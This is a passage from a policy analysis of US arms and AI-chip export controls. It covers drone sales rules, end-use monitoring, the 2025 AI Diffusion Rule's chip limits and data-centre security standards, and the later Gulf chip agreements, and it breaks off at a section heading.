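The State Department went further in September 2025, announcing a shift in drone export policy to open new markets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to 'Open New Markets,' State Department Says* (2025). National Law Review interpreted the announcement to mean that officials would review advanced military drones much as they review fighter jets, which would permit more routine sales to trusted partners.

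There is a good argument for this comparison because a remotely piloted aircraft that returns to base has more in common with a fighter than with a missile. The comparison also lets officials consider the buyer without first overcoming a presumption against the sale based on payload. But it strengthens the assessment of how a buyer governs the use of drones only if reviews of fighter sales include such an assessment, and American monitoring has not covered how foreign air forces use their fighters either.

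### The America First Arms Transfer Strategy

President Trump's order of 6 February 2026, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), changed the priorities for all American arms sales. It gives priority to partners that have invested in their own defence, have an important role or location in American military plans, or contribute to American economic security. It also directs officials to use foreign purchases to expand American arms production. The criteria for priority do not include a partner's ability to use weapons lawfully.

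The order called for clear criteria on which weapons need enhanced end-use monitoring, a stricter form of post-delivery checks. It created a group to coordinate monitoring across three departments and directed officials to plan how to reduce the "onerous" process recipients go through to get permission to pass American weapons to another country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presented these changes as a way to reduce delays and bureaucracy.

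Analysts disagreed about how much the order loosened controls on arms transfers. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argued that the order placed commercial aims above strategic ones and mostly implied lighter regulation. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order, 'Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy'* (2026), stressed that existing duties on licensing, monitoring and onward transfers remained in force, and predicted tighter control of onward transfers in some cases. Both can be right, because officials have wide discretion in carrying out those duties and the order sets their priorities.

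The Pentagon's new criteria, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), followed in May. They require military departments to consider three dangers when recommending a weapon for enhanced monitoring: that an adversary might learn critical technical secrets from it, that its loss might compromise encrypted American communications, and that a terrorist or insurgent might use it if it is easy to carry and hide. A general, admiral or civilian official of similar rank must sign each department's request, and the departments must review every year whether their weapons still need the extra checks.

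For weapons in this group, the memorandum contains a real test of capacity. American inspectors must generally certify the recipient's storage site before delivery, and the United States may not transfer the weapon to an uncertified site. The recipient must first correct any weakness or put other protective measures in place. After delivery, officials check the weapons by serial number. This test is much stronger than a government assurance because inspectors look at the building and the transfer depends on what they find. It measures security capacity and helps control diversion, but none of the three criteria concerns unlawful use by the authorised recipient.

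Its value also depends on whether the inspections take place. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon consolidate DSCA and DTSA to speed up arms sales, boost industry* cites a December 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not routinely carried out end-use monitoring. The article also describes a reorganisation that put the agencies responsible for arms sales and for protecting sensitive technology under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, which it says could speed up deliveries but reduce outside scrutiny.

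According to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, the State Department finished a 90-day overhaul of its arms-export rules in late October 2026. The department plans a general licence for some shipments to highly trusted governments and a presumption of approval for qualifying applications that contain no administrative errors. Officials argued that unnecessary hurdles drive allies to non-US suppliers. The official in charge will next address government-to-government sales and policy under the missile regime.

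### Whether refused buyers went elsewhere

Drone sales figures lend some support to the officials' argument. Al Jazeera reported in January 2023 that, according to SIPRI's arms-transfer database, China had delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to France and the United Kingdom. SIPRI counts deliveries it can identify from open sources, so the exact totals are uncertain, but the difference is too large for missing records to explain.

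These totals cannot show how many of China's customers would have bought American drones under looser rules. Myanmar, which bought Chinese drones, could not have obtained American weapons under any plausible drone policy. Price also mattered. Poland, though a NATO ally and a regular buyer of American arms, ordered Turkish TB2s in 2021, and a TB2 costs far less than a Reaper.

*Who's Prone to Drone?*, a peer-reviewed study by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann in *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, examines which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. It compares countries year by year, using statistical models that account for security threats, wealth and form of government. After China began to export armed drones in about 2011, non-democracies became more likely than democracies to pursue and acquire them. Most countries that first acquired armed drones between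 then and 2019 bought them from China.

This is good evidence that a new supplier changed who could obtain armed drones. It is weaker evidence about American refusals, because the study compares periods and types of government rather than following individual buyers after a refusal. Following buyers would be difficult, since governments seldom publish the applications they reject. EU governments, for example, must tell one another about refused arms licences but keep the details confidential.

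Countries that could not get armed drones from the United States have found substitutes in different ways. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones after the United States turned down its request, then put them up for sale in 2019, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with them. Turkey developed its own drones and sold one model, the TB2, to more than 30 countries. The American refusal may have helped create a competitor, though Turkey had wanted its own arms industry for decades and might have built drones anyway.

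Turkey also shows that a buyer can replace restricted technology after a supplier enforces its conditions. The TB2 used a Canadian camera and targeting sensor. Canada suspended exports of the sensor in 2020 and cancelled the permits in 2021, after finding that Turkey had sent the technology to Azerbaijan for use in Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to its assurances. This did not ground the drones, and Turkish companies soon produced a replacement sensor.

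Refusing a sale can delay or weaken a recipient's drone force even when another supplier makes the sale, because the substitute may be worse. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, maintenance problems meant that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4s was fully able to fly missions in 2019. Gilli and Gilli had argued in "The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?" (*Security Studies*, 2016) that advanced drones were harder to adopt than many analysts assumed, because they required industrial skill, trained organisations and supporting infrastructure. The TB2's success in several wars suggests that simpler drones are easier to adopt.

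### Failure or avoided complicity

Critics of the restrictions conclude that the United States gave up sales and influence without preventing the spread of armed drones. A government that buys from China trains with Chinese instructors and depends on Chinese spare parts, and American officials have no contract they can use to press for fewer civilian deaths. This objection is serious if a supplier's conditions are meant to change what recipients do.

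Defenders can reply that a supplier is responsible for what it contributes, whatever its rivals do. The Council of the European Union guide gives this view a legal basis in the Geneva Conventions. States outside a war have a responsibility not to encourage or assist violations, and arms exporters have particular influence because they can withhold the means to commit them. Under this reading, refusing a transfer can be right even if the buyer gets a similar weapon elsewhere a month later.

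Ethiopia illustrates both positions. In 2021, during the war in Tigray, the United States adopted a policy of denying defence exports to Ethiopia's forces. The Ethiopian government used drones from Turkey, China and Iran. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed more than 50 civilians, and Human Rights Watch identified remnants of a Turkish-made guided bomb. The American policy did not prevent the strike, but the United States had not supplied the bomb. The State Department ended the policy of denial in February 2026 and removed it from the regulations in September (Mondaq, *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR*, 2026).

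The defence is weaker when a supplier refuses to sell one weapon but sells another that serves the same purpose. Saudi Arabia could not buy armed Reapers during its war in Yemen, but it flew American fighters and dropped American bombs. The restriction on drones did little to keep the United States out of the Saudi air campaign.

The rule that most clearly blocked drone sales was the presumption of denial based on payload and range, which was not a condition on use. The drone record is therefore mostly not a test of such conditions, though both sides tend to treat it as one. Buyers did have to sign principles of proper use, but there is little public evidence that they went to China because they refused to sign. The United States did not try offering drones to any government that could show good targeting procedures and refusing those that could not. Such a policy might have lost fewer customers,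 or different ones.

Suppliers can reduce undercutting by acting together. An EU government that wants to approve an arms sale must first consult any other EU government that has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, and must explain its reasons if it goes ahead. This rule discourages undercutting within the EU but does not prevent it, and it does not apply to China or Turkey.

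### When software changes the weapon

A licensing officer judges a weapon as it will be delivered. This is reasonable for an older drone, whose behaviour depends mainly on its airframe, sensors and operators. But if a drone uses AI to find targets, a software update can change which objects it recognises, how it ranks them and whether a person must confirm an attack. The recipient's training and legal review may have been adequate for the delivered version but not for a later one.

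The Arms Trade Treaty is poorly suited to controlling software updates for armed drones. It covers complete weapons, ammunition, and parts exported in a form that allows a weapon to be assembled, but it does not mention software. National controls go further. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar munitions list has separate entries for software and technology, and EU arms licences cover electronic transfers. A targeting update from a European manufacturer may therefore need separate permission, which gives officials a chance to reassess the recipient. However, officials could easily miss a file sent over a network, and they would need to know that the update was significant.

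Post-delivery checks would also miss a software update that let a drone attack without an operator's confirmation, because an inspector comparing serial numbers would find the same drone as before. To detect the change, the inspector would need a record of software versions and a way to verify which one the drone was running.

Under American rules, an underwater drone's legal status already depends partly on its software. A State Department rule that took effect in October 2026 keeps long-endurance vessels of up to 8,000 pounds in their entry on the munitions list only if their makers specially designed them for navigation beyond following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. Simpler vessels generally move to the less restrictive dual-use controls. A manufacturer could export a simpler vessel under those controls and later, without changing the hull, send software that adds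 the navigation abilities the rule treats as militarily important. The department has said it will review its controls on autonomous capabilities more broadly.

The Pentagon requires further testing of its own autonomous weapons after changes to their software. A supplier could ask the same of foreign buyers by listing in the contract which changes need a new review, such as adding a class of target or removing a human confirmation step. The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU guide encourage, but do not require, exporters to reassess a licence when relevant new information appears, and a major software update could count as such information.

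The supplier would have to choose its own standard for human control, because states have not agreed on one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support during 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in UN-sponsored talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implies this requirement. The United States regarded it as useful guidance for complying with the law but not as a legal obligation. A buyer that rejected such a condition could therefore cite the position of the United States, the world's largest arms exporter.

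A supplier whose customer depends on it for regular retraining can ask about past strikes before it provides new software. The supplier loses this leverage if the buyer can retrain the model itself or hire someone else to do it, much as Turkey was able to replace the Canadian sensor. Regular updates also make it harder for the supplier to disclaim responsibility. A company that sends new targeting software during a war, knowing how its customer has used the last version, is more closely involved in the next strike than one that delivered an aircraft five years earlier.

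## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and put the first export controls on model weights. It made exceptions according to the recipient's country, where its parent company was based, the quantity of chips and the security standards it accepted. Arms-transfer rules deal mainly with how a recipient will behave and set few standards for its computers. The AI Diffusion Rule had the opposite emphasis, and even forbade windows in the part of a data centre that houses the servers. BIS never enforced the rule, so its text is evidence of how officials would design a test of recipients, but not of how recipients would respond to one.

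### The data-centre programme of 2024

The rule grew out of a smaller programme that BIS announced in September 2024. BIS already had a list of validated end users, companies that officials approve in advance to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. The list covered only China and India. The Federal Register (2024) notice extended the scheme to data centres in other countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo.

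An applicant had to name its current and potential customers and disclose its dealings with anyone on the main American blacklists. It had to describe how it guarded its buildings, controlled employees' access, logged activity on its machines and investigated break-ins. It also had to estimate how much computing power each intended use required. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, decided on each application. It considered whether it needed to visit the site first, whether the company could prevent misuse and diversion, and how good the host country's export controls were. The host government had to discuss assurances of safe and secure use with the US government.

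After approval, the operator had to report every six months on the chips it held, how it used them, who its customers were and what each customer did with the chips. American officials could inspect the records on site. BIS expected only about ten applications.

The earlier review of individual data centres was close to an export control based on governance capacity, because officials could attach conditions suited to each one. The Diffusion Rule kept this review but placed it within a system of country groups and quantity limits.

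### Three groups of countries

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. If a company and its ultimate parent were both based in these places, the company could buy chips for use there without a licence or a limit on quantity. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. The exporter sent this certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The buyer did not have to meet any security standard to receive chips.

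The most restricted group consisted of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under an American arms embargo, together with Macau. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 25 such destinations. The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for them and for companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated.

Every other country fell into a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Poland, and most other EU members that were not among the 18 allies. Eligibility for the allies' exemption depended on where the parent company was headquartered as well as where the chips were located. A Polish company, for example, could not use it for a data centre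 in Frankfurt, though a German company could.

### The limits in chips

BIS set its limits for the middle group in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit on licensed exports to each country was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

The same division gives the other main limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Licensed chips per country, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
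| The same, with the largest increase for a government assurance | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

A country that bought newer chips with twice the TPP of an H100 would reach its limit with half as many.

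BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its limit, then refuse the rest. Applicants needed a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted a year, which made it harder to reserve a share of the limit without using it. But applications were first come, first served, so a careful hospital network that applied in 2027 could find that less careful companies had already used up its country's limit.

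Small orders avoided this problem because they needed no licence. Any company outside the embargoed group could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year directly from exporters after certifying that it would stay within the limit and avoid forbidden uses and users. BIS reasoned that this was far too little computing power to train the most advanced models. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the rule began to control a model's weights. The exception was more vulnerable to diversion. Only licensed chips counted towards a country's limit, so thirty unrelated companies could import about 51,000 H100s in a year through small orders, slightly more than the country's licensed allowance for three years. BIS relied on certificates and reports from exporters to detect front companies among the buyers.

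A separate exception, meant to keep supply chains working, let private companies import chips to develop, make or store chip products for customers outside the embargoed group. The companies could not use the chips to train models.

### Universal and national validated end users

A company that wanted more chips in the middle group of countries could apply to become a validated end user. The Diffusion Rule divided this status into two kinds.

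Universal status was open only to companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A single authorisation let the holder build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, if it told BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new one. The holder could keep no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American company with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore place up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil.

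Companies from the middle group could also obtain national status, but holders needed a separate authorisation for each country and had to stay within the rising limits in the table. BIS could add requirements to suit the location's risks, which it could not do when granting universal status. The rule was unclear about the host government's role. One passage made an arrangement between that government and the United States a condition of national status, while another provided only that officials "may" seek assurances first.

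BIS said the national limits were set about a year, or one generation of models, behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. Even a company that met every security standard could be held below that level. The limits on universal status had a similar purpose, since the drafters treated American technological leadership as part of national security. American companies would have had to keep half their computing power at home even if all their foreign data centres were in Britain and more secure than their American ones.

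### The standards for data centres

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet the same list of standards. The main cybersecurity standard was the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own data, plus several extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The operator also had to follow published guidance from the National Security Agency on running AI systems securely and keep logs of how customers used them.

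The rule's physical security requirements included a ban on windows around the servers, parts of a Pentagon building code, and either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The rule also required operators to have hardware and software to detect tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. This last requirement matters where the host government is itself a possible threat, but the rule did not explain how a private company was supposed to resist a government.

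The rule set further standards for model weights covered by the new control. An operator had to store them on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection that could reach them. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow interface built for a specific purpose, such as answering queries. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The operator also had to secure this interface against attempts to extract the model through queries, the danger that Khlaaf and colleagues had pointed out.

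The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one. The operator itself could have no ties, including joint research, to those countries' military and intelligence bodies, and no one in those countries could have an ownership stake that let them influence its management.

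Supply-chain standards required the operator to plan secure shipments with the chip supplier, inspect deliveries, report theft or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way others could verify. The operator also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That condition reduced the risk of hidden access, but also kept a competitor's products out of the data centre and left the operator more dependent on American suppliers.

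Twice a year, the operator had to account for its chips at each site, including those it had lost, scrapped, moved or sold. Companies with national status also had to list their customers. When they applied, they had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested timing a signal between a chip and a secure server nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The test can detect a move from Malaysia to northern China but might miss one across a nearby border.

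BIS could audit records and sites, and could withdraw validated status from a company that broke the terms. A weakness was that lost or resold chips no longer counted towards the operator's limit. This is reasonable for chips that have burned out, but it would also let an operator replace stolen chips without exceeding its limit, unless BIS followed up the operator's report.

### Mostly a test of security

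The standards covered the three parts of governance capacity very unevenly:

| Standard | What it mainly measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity baseline | Security capacity | Yearly attestation by an outside assessor |
| Guards, building design, staff vetting | Security capacity | Operator's certification, with possible inspection |
| Ownership and foreign ties | Security capacity and diversion control | Disclosures and government review |
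| Chip counts, customer lists, location checks | Diversion control | Operator's reports and possible audits |
| Ban on supporting repression or human rights abuses | Use governance | A record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan |

The security test was more specific than any in the earlier cases, and an independent expert had to confirm its central part. Evidence on diversion came mainly from the operator, though officials could check it. On use governance, the operator had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection, or to support certain military and intelligence bodies. It also had to monitor its own compliance and notify BIS of any failure. It did not have to test models before customers relied on them, give anyone the authority to stop a harmful use, or show that a court or regulator in its country would intervene.

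Three months earlier, BIS's 2024 programme had required operators to describe in regular reports how they and their customers were using the computing power. The Diffusion Rule dropped these descriptions and kept only the customer list for companies with national status.

The rule also weakened the standard of "demonstrated" capacity by letting applicants offer either a proven record or a credible plan on security, export compliance and human rights. This helped new companies, which have no record, but it let officials accept a promise of capacity. Applicants also had until 15 January 2026 to meet the cybersecurity, physical-security and personnel standards, so chips could have arrived months before those protections were in place.

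Government assurances were even weaker evidence of a country's capacity to govern AI. If a middle-group government committed to protecting advanced chips in line with American security interests, BIS could raise its country's limit by up to 100 per cent, or 50,000 H100s. The rule did not require the government to show that it had inspectors, a working customs service or a record of prosecuting smugglers. Officials might have insisted on these in negotiations, but no country was ever listed as having given an assurance.

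### Control of closed model weights

The rule created a new entry on the American control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability and committed to considering better measures as they appeared. Models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so officials thought controlling them would achieve nothing.

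The control covered only closed models, whose developers had not published the weights. BIS judged that for the time being the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model trained above the threshold. Companies could retrain an open model without the control applying to it, as long as the extra training stayed within set bounds. The control also did not apply to a closed model if its training had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model. So if a developer anywhere published a very capable model, the United States would stop checking who received closed models that were no better, because anyone who wanted to misuse one could download the open model instead.

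The rule would also apply to some model weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign company trained a model above the threshold on chips covered by American controls, exporting the weights could require an American licence. The Commerce Department also warned cloud companies about training such a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, since the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent.

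BIS would presume against licensing weights to recipients based outside the favoured countries, on the grounds that even one leak could be permanent. Companies based in the favoured countries could receive weights without a licence and store them anywhere outside the embargoed group, but unlike chip buyers, they had to use a facility that met the cybersecurity, physical-security and personnel standards. Given the risk of a permanent leak, it made sense to require good security of everyone who held weights, including allies.

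Limits on chips could not have replaced this control. A country's full allowance of 50,000 H100s, running in one cluster at 40 per cent of peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A validated end user with 320,000 could perform as many in about ten days. BIS therefore barred validated end users from training controlled models outside the favoured countries without permission, and from renting out chips to train them for companies based outside those countries. They could still let customers anywhere query a finished model.

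### How well the list of allies fits the reasons for it

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the 18 allies, but worded them differently for chips and for weights. In the part on chips, it said that the allies' governments had "implemented measures to prevent diversion" and that their business conditions would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. In the part on weights, it said that the governments had taken measures "with a view to preventing diversion" and that the expected benefits were economic. The wording for weights is weaker, because a measure that aims to prevent diversion may not do so, and a country can use AI profitably without serving American foreign policy.

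The first reason concerns the recipient government's capacity, which the allies on the list plausibly had, but it does not explain why other countries were left out. All EU members apply the same dual-use regulation, yet only ten were on the list. Taiwan was included although it does not take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, while Poland, which does, was excluded. These comparisons are not conclusive, because membership and written law are weak evidence of enforcement, and Taiwan may enforce its controls better than some Wassenaar members. But the rule contained no findings about any country's enforcement, so neither Poland nor an American exporter could see where Poland had fallen short.

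The second reason explains more of the list. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or equipment that the AI industry cannot easily do without, and several other countries on the list are long-standing intelligence partners of the United States. The United States seems to have chosen the countries that it judged most important to its AI industry and trustworthy with its products, with export controls as one consideration. A government may reasonably choose partners that way, but a middle-group state could not have earned a place by hiring more customs inspectors. The rule let such a state raise its limit but included no procedure for joining the list.

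The split within the EU would also have been hard to enforce. Goods move freely between Germany and Poland, so American limits on Poland's chip imports would have depended largely on German buyers keeping their promises not to pass chips on.

### Objections and withdrawal

BIS issued the rule a week before President Trump took office in January 2025 and invited comments only afterwards, as export law allows. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The docket later recorded 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

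Mondaq reports that several prominent American technology companies complained that the rule would hold back American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes a similar split between people who expected the United States to lose its competitive advantage and people who welcomed the limits on what adversaries could obtain.

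The drafters had answered part of the business complaint in advance by pointing to the exceptions for allies, small orders and manufacturing, and by estimating that companies would have to make only about 800 more submissions to the government. They also argued that controls on a few countries were not enough, because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. This is a good reason to make exporters report where chips go, but a weaker reason to limit how many a well-secured company in a low-risk country may buy. The drafters justified those limits by claiming that some risk of theft remains even with a trusted company in an allied country, and that a staged release would give time to understand each generation of models before the largest clusters and the weights spread. Someone who doubts that an extra year would be used well, or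 who thinks foreign suppliers would meet the demand, has little reason to accept the limits.

Governments in the middle group objected instead to their rank. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS itself adopted this objection under the new administration, citing diplomatic tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status. In the rule, BIS had argued that these countries would lose little of practical value. They could train models short of the frontier, their companies could apply for national status, and anyone could still use the most advanced American models over a network, since the rule placed no new restrictions on such use.

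Hosted access delivers most of a model's benefits, but the provider's government can cut it off. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it required licences for two of Anthropic's models. A government worried about this dependence would want its own chips and weights, which the rule restricted.

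On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. That new rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. No company had to meet the Diffusion Rule's security standards to keep its supply of chips, and no country reached its limit.

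## US chip exports from the Gulf agreements to the November 2026 rule

The Diffusion Rule set out in advance the security standards a company would have to meet to buy large numbers of chips. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it published no standard to replace it. For the next year and a half, American officials negotiated the terms of the largest foreign sales, mostly with Gulf governments and their companies. In November 2026 they returned to a general rule, which sorts buyers mainly by the risk that chips or their computing power will reach China.

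According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS continued in the meantime to enforce the licence requirement for three groups of countries, which it lists for national-security concerns, missile proliferation and American arms embargoes. It also enforced the requirement for companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau, wherever they operated. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the missile group, so their companies had to apply for licences and accept the conditions attached. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the groups, and most buyers there needed no licence.

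The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. The way officials shelved the rule led exporters to ask whether this requirement had lapsed too. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that BIS had issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied.

### Microsoft and G42

Negotiation over a recipient's governance began before the Diffusion Rule. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and the company had promised to remove their equipment. Microsoft's president took a seat on G42's board.

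The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", drawn up in consultation with both governments. Despite its name, it consisted of promises by companies to governments. Microsoft said the agreement covered trade, security and responsible AI, so it dealt at least nominally with the governance of AI use as well as security and diversion. The public summary was too general for an outsider to tell what G42 would have to do before using a model in, say, policing.

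The first large licence set more concrete conditions. According to press reports in December 2024, the Commerce Department let Microsoft ship advanced chips to a data centre it ran in the UAE, provided the company barred staff from countries under an American arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List. An inspector can check this against staff records. The licence also placed the duty on an American company, which the United States can fine or prosecute far more easily than an Emirati one. The arrangement tested Microsoft's ability to run a secure site in the UAE more than the UAE's ability to govern AI. G42's main concession was to give up Chinese suppliers. This had some security value, since network equipment can contain hidden backdoors, but it also aligned G42 with the United States over China.

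### The agreements of 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president announced a much larger arrangement in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It included a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus, with American companies operating much of the capacity. The UAE promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones, including on diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

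Saudi Arabia signed a "strategic AI partnership" with the United States in November 2025, during its crown prince's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The GB300 is a newer Nvidia chip with more than twice the TPP of an H100. Microsoft had disclosed the size of its own licences for the UAE, counting in A100s, an older chip with a TPP of 4,992.

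| Permission | Quantity stated | Approximate number of H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, licences under President Biden | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, licences of September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 |
| G42 and Humain, November 2025, each | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | at least 70,000 |
| Reported UAE framework, per year | 500,000 advanced chips | at least 1 million, if all were GB300s |

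The licences for G42 and Humain were not especially large by the standards of the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a national validated end user hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. But the conditions on these licences were not public, as the rule's had been. The Commerce Department said only that the two companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". These may have been as strict as the rule's, or stricter, but a company in Kenya or Poland could not learn from them what it would need to build to get similar treatment.

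The Saudi licence did not depend on the country's own institutions being ready either. Humain had already held permission to buy its chips for months when the American assessment for the nuclear agreement recorded the gaps in Saudi export controls. A supplier can reasonably license a well-guarded data centre in a country with weak customs law, because the operator's own controls may be enough. But the supplier then depends heavily on that operator, which in this case belonged to the state, because no competent local authority would notice if chips went missing.

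The UAE's matching investment is harder to defend as a test of governance capacity, because a fund can finance a data centre in Texas whether or not anyone in Abu Dhabi tracks where the chips go. The investment might still discourage diversion, since a government with billions of dollars of assets in the United States has something to lose if it breaks its commitments. But it also gives American officials a reason to overlook a breach, because suspending chip exports could cost the United States that investment.

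### What Chinese buyers of the H200 must show

The terms for China were public. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls for a description of the buyer's physical security and the exporter's certification that the buyer will screen its own customers. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) is worded more firmly, requiring applicants to demonstrate that the purchaser "has adopted" compliance procedures, including customer screening.

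A Chinese cloud company could therefore improve its chance of a licence by improving its security, an option the Diffusion Rule had not given it. The procedures protect against outsiders whom the United States has excluded, but they give little protection against the Chinese state, which could order the company to provide computing power. They also do not include testing what customers build.

### The draft of March 2026

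In early March 2026, news organisations described a draft rule that would have applied the Gulf approach worldwide, with requirements that depended on the size of the purchase. Purchases below about 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a fairly simple review. For larger clusters, companies would have needed clearance before applying for a licence and might have had to disclose their business plans or admit American inspectors. If one company held more than about 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and make matching investments in American AI.

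The principle behind the bands was sound, since a theft or change of policy matters more at a larger site. Inspections in the middle band could have produced direct evidence of a company's security capacity. The top band was less well designed. A cluster of 200,000 GB300s has at least the TPP of 400,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed any national validated end user in one country even in 2027. At that size the recipient state's ability to supervise the operator matters most, but the draft required a promise and money from the state. A rich country without a regulator might therefore have qualified when a poor one with a capable regulator did not.

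The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month, before publishing it for comment. For the next eight months the United States again had no general rule for large sales to countries outside its restricted groups.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025, promotes AI exports. Companies had until 30 June 2026 to submit proposals. Groups of companies offer a "full-stack" package, which must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Chosen packages get priority for federal help, including loans and loan guarantees.

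Under the president's order, each proposal must name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal support it wants, and comply with export controls. These requirements mostly concern the sellers. The security measures in a package could raise a recipient's security capacity, because the customer would buy them along with the chips. But the order does not require the customer's government to have a working regulator, or to gain one through the sale. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and a country qualifies as a market by being willing to buy American, so the programme rewards alignment fairly directly.

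### The UAE's new status in July 2026

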